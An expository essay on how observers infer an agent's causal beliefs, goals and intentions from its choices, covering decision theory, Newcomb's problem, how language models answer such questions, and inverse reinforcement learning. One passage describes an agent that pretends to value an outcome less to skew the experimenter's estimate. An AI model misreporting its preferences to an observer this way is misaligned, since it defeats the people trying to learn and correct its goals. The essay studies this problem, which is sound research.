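In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) has the agent first choose a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then bet on the rest. One variable causes another, in the agent's view, if changing the first while holding all other variables fixed changes how the agent bets on the second.

Schenone's main example concerns the ability, education and lifetime earnings of a Mr Kane. If he chose to get a degree, his choice is evidence of his ability, so it may change an agent's bets on his earnings even if the agent thinks degrees have no effect on earnings. A degree that someone forced him to get is not evidence of his ability. To find out whether the agent thinks education itself affects earnings, the observer holds Mr Kane's ability fixed, changes his education from a college degree to a doctorate, and sees whether the agent's bets on his earnings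 change.

Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its state space leaves out no relevant variable. Three axioms then connect its causal views with its probabilities:

- Causes never form a circle.
- However many causes of a variable the agent has observed or fixed, the remaining ones still carry information about it.
- Two variables that don't cause each other are independent once the agent knows the causes of both.

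These axioms hold exactly when a directed graph without cycles represents the agent's preferences, and the arrows in that graph must match Schenone's definition of a cause. Under a fourth axiom, once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it doesn't matter whether it observed those values or someone set them. With this axiom, the observer can use the agent's ordinary beliefs to calculate what it would believe after an intervention. For example, suppose education affected earnings only through ability. To find the chance of high earnings after forced education, the observer would multiply the chance of each ability level given that education by the chance of high earnings given that ability level, then add the results.

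Schenone assumes that a dollar has the same utility in every state. If that is false, the observer will infer the wrong probabilities but may still infer the right causal arrows, because the arrows depend only on whether the agent's bets change. A farmer who needs money more in a drought will bet the same way on June after someone turns the needle, as long as the needle itself doesn't change how much she needs money. Schenone intends the axioms as standards for a statistician's model and doesn't claim that people satisfy them.

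Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, do without interventions by the observer. Instead, he shows the agent different sets of data and sees how often it chooses each action. In their main example, a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug that almost always clears plaque from the brain. Tangles in the brain are another correlate of Alzheimer's disease. Her data include these 80 patients:

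| Found in the brain | Patients | Of whom healthy | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Plaque only | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Tangles only | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |

Three quarters of the patients without plaque have no tangles, compared with one quarter of those with plaque. If the doctor thinks that treatment affects tangles, she expects the drug to give a ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5 chance of health. Without it, she expects ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.4, so she prescribes it. If she instead thinks that tangles came first and influenced which patients got the drug, she uses the overall share with tangles, one half, for both options. The chance of health is then ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 with the drug and ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5 without it, so she doesn't prescribe it.

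To work out the doctor's causal graph, the observer can use data in which plaque is unrelated to everything else. If she is then always indifferent between treatments, she must think that treatment affects health only through plaque. By repeating this for other sets of variables, and then for pairs, he can find the shortest causal chains from her action to the outcome. He can also find which outcome she cares about and which variables she thinks influenced past choices. But he can't tell, for example, whether she thinks plaque harms health only directly or also through tangles, because she would act the same way in both cases. Ellis and Thysen assume that she cares about one outcome and never revises her graph in response to the data, and they put some restrictions on the graph itself.

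| | What the observer must see | What he can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Piermont | A ranking of all interventions, including conditional ones | The equations, if the agent cares about every variable |
| Schenone | Bets on the remaining variables after each intervention | The full graph of direct causes |
| Ellis and Thysen | Choices of action and the data behind them | The outcome the agent cares about, the shortest causal chains and any confounding variables |

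Ellis and Thysen's method seems the most practical of the three, since a drug company can show a doctor different trial results but can't control whether June is dry. How well an agent adapts to a changed environment may also reveal something about its causal model.

### Causing an outcome or receiving a sign of it

All three methods assume that the agent evaluates an action by what it would bring about, but some agents may instead evaluate it by what it indicates. Schwarz distinguishes the two in *Three kinds of preference*. An agent causally prefers X to Y if it judges that things would be better if X were the case than if Y were. It evidentially prefers X to Y if it judges that things are better if X is the case than if Y is.

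Richard Jeffrey's theory gives the evidential value of an act *x* as

Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *V*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the states *y*, P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given that the agent does *x*, and *V* is the value of doing *x* in that state. Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed a causal alternative in 1978. They replaced P(*y* | *x*) with the probability that *y* would be the case if the agent did *x*. If the act can't affect *y*, this is just the probability of *y*.

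The barometer doesn't separate the two theories, even though an untouched needle at "rain" is evidence of rain. Suppose that June is wet four years in ten, but nine in ten when the untouched needle points to "rain". If the farmer turns the needle herself, its position depends on her hand and no longer on the pressure. The probability of rain given that she has turned it is still 0.4, so turning it is worthless on both theories. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern traces this to an axiom of causal modelling, which implies that an intervention normally gives no evidence about anything it doesn't affect.

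Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree when the act itself is evidence. Suppose low pressure makes the farmer restless, which makes her fiddle with the barometer. Turning the needle then raises the probability of rain for her, perhaps from 0.35 to 0.6, without causing any. If rain is worth 20 to her, turning the needle is worth up to 5 under evidential theory and nothing under causal theory. Defenders of evidential theory may reply that she would notice her restlessness and would then learn nothing new from turning the needle (the "tickle defence"). Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this defence works for some processes of rational deliberation. Stern objects that it fails if her act is still evidence after she has taken her inclinations into account.

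The theories can also recommend different choices when an agent already knows something about the result of its act. Suppose an oracle tells the farmer that the needle will point to "rain" at noon. If she leaves it alone, only low pressure could put it there, so she can expect rain. If she turns it to "rain" herself, the reading isn't evidence of low pressure. An evidential agent who wants rain would therefore pay to leave the needle alone, even though this wouldn't affect the weather.

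### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time whichever the agent does, has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. If utility is proportional to money, the evidential values are

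- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

In the causal calculation, *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, and the agent's choice can't change it. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*p*, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *p* is.

Turning the needle breaks its link with the pressure, but choosing a box doesn't break the link with the prediction, because the predictor was forecasting that very choice. Following Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, Stern argues that the dispute may be about what counts as a choice. An agent that treated its choice as an intervention would regard it as independent of the prediction, so it would take both boxes even if it followed evidential theory. But the agent knows the predictor is usually right, so it has little reason to think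 its choice is an intervention.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) ends by challenging anyone who sees Newcomb's problem as a threat to evidential decision theory to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could have the probabilities that the case requires. This demand is fair when the agent is human, but it is easier to meet when the agent is a computer program, because a predictor could run an identical copy in advance.

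### What a price reveals

We calculated the difference in utility between two outcomes by dividing the most the farmer would pay for influence by the shift in probability. To do this, an observer has to know which shift the farmer has in mind. A causal agent considers how much paying would raise the outcome's probability, while an evidential agent considers how much more likely the outcome is given that it pays. If the restless farmer pays 5 to turn the needle, an observer who assumes she is a causal agent will conclude that she thinks turning it brings rain or that she enjoys turning it. If she pays nothing, an observer who assumes she is an evidential agent will conclude that she doesn't care about rain.

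In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent gives up $1,000 for a 0.98 higher probability that the opaque box contains $1 million, so its choice shows that it values those contents at more than about $1,020. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever the opaque one contains, so its choice reveals nothing about how much it wants the million.

An observer who assumes that an agent treats taking one box as an intervention can explain that choice only by supposing that the agent thinks the choice affects what is in the boxes. Schenone's distinction between choosing and being forced suggests a better test. The observer can toss a coin, whose result the predictor can't foresee, to decide how many boxes the agent takes, and then offer the agent bets on whether the opaque box is full. The agent's bets will depend on the coin if it thinks that taking boxes affects their contents, but not if it is an evidential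 agent without that belief.

Even when the observer knows that the agent follows causal theory, a choice may not reveal its initial causal preference. Schwarz gives an example with three options and a reliable predictor:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

An agent that gives "predicted C" a probability above 1/11 causally prefers B to A. But as it leans toward B, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw B, which makes A look better. Schwarz argues that a rational agent would eventually settle on A, the only stable choice. Choices would then reveal, at most, a third kind of preference, which depends on how the agent's beliefs change as it deliberates. It isn't yet clear how an observer could infer the agent's utilities from this kind of preference. The difficulty doesn't arise for offers like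 the farmer's, where she learns nothing new about the outcome by deciding whether to pay.

### How language models answer

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, they found that models that reasoned better about such problems were more likely to favour taking one box, as were models that scored higher on general tests. DTBench is a later version from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on the 407 questions.

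The 2026 post also describes an informal test of seven models, four American (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). All seven said they would take one box. The tester then reduced the possible prize in the opaque box to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential values are about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both, so taking both boxes is the better choice under either theory. DeepSeek and Kimi switched, Qwen declined to answer, and the other four still took one box. Grok did so even after calculating that it would get less money on average.

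The models also considered a case in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, while evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, unless one accepts the tickle defence. Qwen again declined, and the other six said they would smoke, though Kimi wasn't very confident.

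Taking one box but choosing to smoke fits neither theory in its simple form. It fits functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. But the models may just be repeating familiar answers from their training text. The tester used only a few prompts, and slight changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence. An earlier informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, also found that every model took one box, and warned that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

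Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi with reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The training made Kimi more favourable to causal decision theory, which recommends defecting even against a copy.

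A model might cooperate with its copy because it cares how the copy does, or because it cares only about its own payoff and takes its cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses answers to Newcomb-like questions, including one about exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma, to measure how similar two models are. To distinguish these motives, an investigator could tell the model that its copy has already cooperated before it chooses. An evidential agent that cares only about its own payoff would defect, because its choice is no longer evidence about what the copy did. A model that cares enough about the copy's payoff would still cooperate.

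## How much of an agent's goal can be recovered by changing its environment?

A single left turn by a mouse in a maze shows very little about what the mouse wants, because the value of turning left depends on what it can reach from there. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's whole course of behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the observer models the agent as maximising the total over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. They hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines that could learn a task by watching someone do it well.

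The observer has to find only the agent's reward function. He already knows the possible situations, the actions open to the agent and the transition rule, which gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. He also sees the agent's policy for every situation. He assumes that the agent knows the transition rule, so he doesn't have to separate its beliefs from its desires.

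### What one environment leaves open

Let *P*<sub>*π*</sub> be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy *π*, and *P*<sub>*a*</sub> the table when it takes action *a* everywhere. Let *R* list the reward of each situation, and let *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount for each step that the agent has to wait for a reward. Ng and Russell proved that *π* is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

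(*P*<sub>*π*</sub> − *P*<sub>*a*</sub>)(*I* − *γP*<sub>*π*</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − *γP*<sub>*π*</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each situation. The condition therefore means that the agent never gains by taking *a* once and then going back to its policy.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because an agent that values all situations equally has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that nobody can detect a constant added to every reward, or a change of scale. They regard these changes as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. They worry more about reward functions that differ in substance but predict the same behaviour in one environment.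 Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square X. It may want only X, or it may also get a smaller reward from square Y and pass through Y whenever it is on a shortest path. If the experimenter moves the walls so that X is 11 steps away and Y only 4, and the agent now goes to Y, Y must be worth something to it.

Many researchers model an agent that favours better actions without always choosing the best one. How often it takes each action shows how much better that action is, but this still doesn't determine the reward function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit such an agent's policy:

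*r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*, *a*) = log *π*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a* | *s*) + *ν*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) − *γ*E[*ν*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*s*′)].

Here *π*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* at time *t*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. *ν* can be any function that is zero at the end.

Switching from one *ν* to another is called potential shaping. For example, suppose a mouse can reach cheese either by turning left at a fork and going through a side chamber, or by turning right and going down a corridor. If we ignore discounting, a mouse that only wants cheese will behave just like one that also gets a reward of 5 for turning left and loses 5 on leaving the chamber. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result that an observer who sees an agent in only one environment can identify its rewards for actions only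 up to changes of this kind, however much the observer sees. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions.

The experimenter can tell the two mice apart by rebuilding the maze so that the left turn leads straight to the cheese. The mouse with the extra rewards would then get 5 for turning left without losing it later.

### An experimenter who can set any rule

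Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can choose any transition rule and see what the agent would do in every situation. Their algorithm needs only two actions.

1. **Find the best and worst situations.** The experimenter pairs the situations up. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner. An optimal agent settles in the better of the two, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best situation. He finds the worst one in the same way.
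2. **Measure the rest against them.** The best and worst situations now become permanent once the agent enters them. Everywhere else, one action lets the agent stay put and the other is a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble until he knows roughly where the agent would switch.

Suppose the best outcome has reward 1, the worst has reward 0 and a third has an unknown reward *r*. One action yields the third outcome. The other yields the best with probability *x* and otherwise the worst, so its expected reward is *x*. The agent takes the gamble if *x* is above *r* and the third outcome if *x* is below it. If *r* is really 0.3, the search goes like this:

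| *x* | The agent takes | *r* lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | the gamble | 0 and 1/2 |
| 1/4 | the third outcome | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 3/8 | the gamble | 1/4 and 3/8 |
| 5/16 | the gamble | 1/4 and 5/16 |
| 9/32 | the third outcome | 9/32 and 5/16 |
| 19/64 | the third outcome | 19/64 and 5/16 |
| 39/128 | the gamble | 38/128 and 39/128 |

Seven choices locate *r* within an interval of width 1/128. The experimenter can test all the other situations at the same time, because each one has its own gamble. With 100 situations, he needs about seven experiments to find the best, seven to find the worst and seven to measure all the others. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/*ε*, where *d* is the number of situations and *ε* is the error he will accept.

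This experimenter sets the probabilities himself, so unlike Ramsey's, he doesn't need an ethically neutral proposition. But he has to assume that the agent believes those probabilities.

An experimenter who can change the environment still can't recover everything about an agent's goal. The zero point and the unit of reward remain arbitrary. An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including what an agent with strong preferences would do, so Amin and Singh don't require the algorithm to recognise it. They also attach rewards only to situations, so their model can't represent an agent that cares how it reached a situation. If the agent's utility is state-dependent, the experimenter has to treat each combination of payoff and state as a separate situation. A situation may also have a high reward only because of what the agent expects to do with it later, so the experimenter may mistake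 a means for an end.

### A limited choice of environments

Experimenters may have only a fixed set of environments to choose from. A psychologist, for example, can put walls in a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. Each observation rules out some of the reward functions that were still possible. Before each experiment, the experimenter calculates what volume of reward functions each environment would rule out if the agent behaved in the least informative way, and picks the environment that would rule out the most. Amin and Singh prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy if it is allowed somewhat more experiments, by a logarithmic factor.

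They tested the greedy rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method they tried still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule's largest error averaged 0.27. The better of two ways of picking mazes at random averaged 0.97, which the greedy rule had reached after 16 mazes.

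Some uncertainty about rewards doesn't matter, because it would never change what anyone should do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the environment in which uncertainty would do the most harm. Let *V*\*(*R*, *T*) be the most reward that any policy can get under reward function *R* and transition rule *T*, and *V*<sup>*π*</sup>(*R*, *T*) what policy *π* gets. They choose the *T* that gives

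max over *T* of min over *π* of E[*V*\*(*R*, *T*) − *V*<sup>*π*</sup>(*R*, *T*)],

where the average is over the reward functions that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the left corner of a maze is worth 1 to a mouse, and the right corner is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If a wall blocks the right corner, going left is best whatever the right corner is worth, so the expected loss is zero. If both corners are open and equally near, going left loses 1 when the right corner is worth 2, and going right loses 1 when it is worth 0. The expected loss is 0.5 either way, so the experimenter should watch the mouse in the open maze.

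The simpler of their two algorithms repeats three steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the current probabilities.
2. Find the environment with the largest unavoidable expected loss for that sample.
3. Watch an expert act there and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

In one experiment, the expert had to reach any one of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. The algorithm chose three mazes and used two runs from each to locate all the goals and most of the lava. A single maze would not have been enough, because the expert always walks to the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, and some had no route to any goal.

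The second algorithm is an approximate version for larger problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried it on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method watched 50 expert runs, and the researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward function in environments the method had never seen. In these results, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

| | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
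|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

On every task, watching the expert in several chosen environments worked better than watching it in just one. But choosing those environments carefully beat choosing them at random on only two tasks. The averages come from ten runs or fewer, with standard errors of up to 13 points. On Swimmer, a program that copied the expert's actions scored 130, so inferring the reward isn't always the best way to reproduce a skill.

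These experiments came without a guarantee, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a related method. The method goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where the agent's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from relying on the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. But the guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer has listed in advance, so the method can't discover a goal that depends on features missing from the list.

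As few as two environments can be enough to identify a reward if their transition rules differ in the right ways. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that this is possible when the environments' transition tables are linearly independent. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour elsewhere may not need to identify the reward fully. Environments also differ in how much they reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair in which a reward learned in the first works in both, while a reward learned in the second may fail in the first. This is because the agent in the second environment never has to choose between some of the things that matter in the first.

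### Mistaken and strategic agents

All these methods assume that the agent acts nearly optimally. Random slips do little harm if the observer allows for them, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do by assuming that the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher value. Villin and colleagues show that if the observer's model of the agent is wrong, for example about how noisy its choices are, their guarantee still holds with an added error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal behavior. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. If a mouse turns left at every fork out of habit, an observer who expects only random slips will conclude that it values whatever is on the left.

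The agent must also know how its environment has changed. If it thinks the odds are only half what was promised, like the farmer who doubted that the investigator could control the rain, the search will put *r* at about 0.6 instead of 0.3, and further halving will only narrow the range around the wrong value. The experimenter can reduce this risk by letting the agent practise under each new rule until its behaviour settles.

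Finally, the agent must not try to influence what the observer concludes. Suppose it knows that the experimenter will later sell it the third outcome every day, at a price equal to his estimate of *r*. If it takes the gamble when *x* is 1/4, it gives up 0.05 once but lowers every later price by about 0.05 or more. An agent that thinks ahead would therefore pretend to value the third outcome less than it does.

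This motive disappears if the agent and the observer want the same thing. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2022), by Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, a learner can unlock doors for a person who is trying to reach a target in a maze, but it doesn't know where the target is. Each plan it commits to for the doors in effect gives the person a new maze, and her route is evidence about the target. Both get the same reward, so she gains nothing by misleading the learner, whereas a rival might gain by misleading an experimenter.

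### When the kind of irrationality is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if he doesn't know how an agent falls short of rationality. They explain behaviour by a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. At least three explanations then fit any policy:

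- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for each action it in fact takes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for each action it in fact takes, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of an agent's behavior also has a counterpart that reverses both the goal and the quality of the planning, yet predicts the same behavior. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may love cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and plan as badly as possible.

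Watching the mouse in more mazes can't rule out the mirror image, because it predicts the same behaviour in every maze. If the mouse turned right in a rebuilt maze, that would rule out a reward for turning left, but the observer could replace it with a reward for turning left in the old maze and right in the new one.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Given a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a few more lines will compute the policy and build those three explanations from it. They are therefore about as simple as the simplest possible explanation, and the mirror image is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a true account of a person's goals and biases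 would be much longer, because it would have to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope of inferring preferences from behavior. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. If we assume that a mouse gets what it wants more often than it would by moving at random, we can reject the explanation that it hates cheese. Other researchers have assumed that people have particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and have estimated the biases and preferences together. This works if the real bias is one of those the researchers considered.

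The mirror images matter to anyone who wants to help the agent, even if, as a behaviourist could add, they make no difference to prediction. The concert producer's mistake about her advertising agent mattered in much the same way once she designed his contract. Every test so far has assumed that agents tend to choose what they value more, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't establish this. I think their result is correct but less damaging than it first appears.

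### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Observers often want to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this is possible even if the observer knows the agent's goal. They assume that the agent has a causal model, maximises expected utility, and knows the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

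Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In a version with 100 patients, the numbers are:

| | Patients | Well after treatment A | Well after treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Poor blood pressure | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The system chooses A, which makes 60 patients well, over B, which makes 40 well. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The 40 whose blood pressure was already good will respond as before. But the data don't show how the other 60 would respond, so the system might expect either treatment to cure all of them or none. It may expect 40 to 100 patients to be well with A, and 20 to 80 with B. A's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to 80 patients, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

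He could rule out B if the new environment differed less from the old one. If 90 patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and A cured all of them and B half, the system would expect A to cure at least 90 in the new environment and B at most 55, so it would have to choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison excludes every decision that the observed behaviour can exclude. For any decision it fails to exclude, some causal model fits all the observed behaviour and makes that decision at least as good as the others.

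Seeing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent is pursuing a different goal and the observer doesn't know how it relates to the one he measured. If the observer knows that at least 90 per cent of the patients he considers healthy are also healthy by the agent's standard, he can recover some bounds, but they are wider than before.

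### What successful adaptation shows

An agent that does well in many changed environments also reveals what it knows about them. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent chooses optimally after every intervention in a large class, an observer who knows its utility function can work out the causal model of its environment from its choices. Amin and Singh instead assume that the observer knows what the agent believes, and try to recover its reward.

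The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The farmer, for example, sows maize only if she thinks the probability of a wet June is above one half. Suppose an experimenter tells her that he will leave June's weather alone with probability *m* and otherwise make it dry. If she thinks that an undisturbed June is wet with probability *p*, the overall probability is *mp*. If she switches to barley when *m* falls below 5/8, then 5/8 × *p* = 1/2, so *p* is 0.8. If the experimenter sets the air pressure low and she now switches at 5/9, she gives an undisturbed June a 0.9 probability of being wet when the pressure is low. Moving a barometer needle by hand would leave her switching point at 5/8. By combining many interventions, he can recover every cause of her utility, including causes that she can't observe.

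If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model and may miss weak causes. When the agent's utility falls only slightly short of the optimum, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments, in which a variable affects the spread of utility but not its average.

Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent this adaptable must have learned a causal model. This is true in the sense that its policy contains the same information as such a model. But a long enough list of instructions, one for each intervention, would also contain that information, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent reasons about causes. The theorem also requires the agent to succeed across a very wide range of changes, and an agent that adapts to only a few of them may have learned only part of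 the model.

The proof covers only decisions that don't change anything else in the environment that affects utility. The farmer's choice of crop qualifies because it doesn't change the weather, but the mouse's choices don't, because each turn changes its location. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to cases like the mouse's.

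## How can one tell an outcome wanted for itself from one wanted as a means?

An experimenter who rebuilds a maze may find that a mouse highly values reaching a side chamber, but not whether it likes the chamber itself or only wants the cheese behind it. The farmer's payments for rain leave the same doubt. She may want rain as a means of growing her maize or as an end because she likes wet weather, and she may well have both reasons.

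### Three probes

Suppose a farmer has sown maize this year and pays a pilot £3 to seed the clouds, which raises the chance of a wet June from 0.4 to 0.6. An investigator suspects that she wants the rain for the sake of the maize. He can guarantee her the harvest, prevent the seeding from affecting the maize, or offer her a cheaper way to get the same harvest, and in each case see whether she stops paying the pilot.

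| Change in her circumstances | If rain is only a means to maize | If rain is an end |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant guarantees her a full crop whatever the weather | She stops paying the pilot | She goes on paying |
| Plastic sheeting keeps the rain off her maize | She stops paying | She goes on paying |
| Well water will do the maize as much good for £1 | She buys the water instead | She goes on paying the pilot |

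More than one of these tests is worth trying, because each can mislead in its own way. She may not trust the merchant, may think rain will seep under the sheeting, or may dislike the smell of the well.

If she has both reasons, the most she will pay should fall without reaching zero. Suppose she would pay at most £4 for the seeding before the sheeting goes up and at most £1 afterwards. Dividing each amount by the shift of 0.2 gives the value she places on a wet June, which is £20 before the sheeting and £5 after. So a quarter of the original value had nothing to do with maize, provided that the maize and non-maize parts simply add.

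The investigator has to be careful about which outcome he guarantees and which causal link he cuts. If he guaranteed the rain instead of the maize, she would stop paying the pilot whether she wanted rain for itself or for the maize. She would also stop in either case if the aircraft no longer brought rain. From these tests he can learn that she is paying for rain and not for the sight of the aircraft, but not why she wants rain.

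### Definitions of intention

Several formal definitions of intention use the same kind of comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an action *a* with a reference set of alternatives, which often contains only doing nothing. An agent intends to affect some variables by doing *a* if they belong to a set *O* such that

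E[*U* after *a*] ≤ max over *a*′ of E[*U* after *a*′, with *O* as *a* would have made it],

and no smaller part of *O* meets the condition. In other words, once the agent has what it was after, some alternative is at least as good as *a*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow *O* to contain several variables because an agent may have several sufficient reasons. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Only a guarantee of both deaths would remove his reason to plant it, so he intends both. If he gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, a guarantee of Rufus's death alone would remove his reason, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

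The definition does badly with a student who studies for an exam:

- Study → Grades → Job

Good grades and a job are each worth 10 to the student, and studying takes away 1, so studying gives her 19. If the grades were guaranteed, she could skip studying and get 20, because the job would follow. The grades alone therefore meet the condition. If only the job were guaranteed, skipping studying would give her 10, so she would still study. The pair of grades and job fails because the grades alone are enough. So the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, although it is one of her two ends.

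Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which good grades produce, and giving it the value previously assigned to the grades. Accomplishment and job are then both necessary to remove her reason for studying, so she intends both. This gives the right answer, but it makes her intention depend on how detailed the diagram is, which they accept. In one version of the trolley problem, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops. The person who diverts it intends only to hit him if the diagram has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if one variable covers both.

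Under another definition, an agent intends a particular result only if that result is the best of those the agent thinks possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that this can pick out results the agent can't influence. Their example is a program that recommends videos and gains from the time people spend watching. Its best possible result is a user falling asleep with the app running, so under this definition it intends only that kind of watching, not the watching it causes by showing addictive videos.

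Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee a result only in some settings, where a setting fixes all the background facts. An agent with policy *π* intentionally causes a result in a setting if there is an alternative policy *π̂* such that

E<sub>*π*</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>*π̂*</sub>[*U*, with *Y* as *π* would make it in the settings *W*].

Here *Y* must include the result and *W* the setting, and neither may contain anything superfluous. To see how this works, suppose the farmer wants rain only for her maize and the aircraft also make a noise:

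- Seeding → Rain → Maize → Utility
- Seeding → Noise

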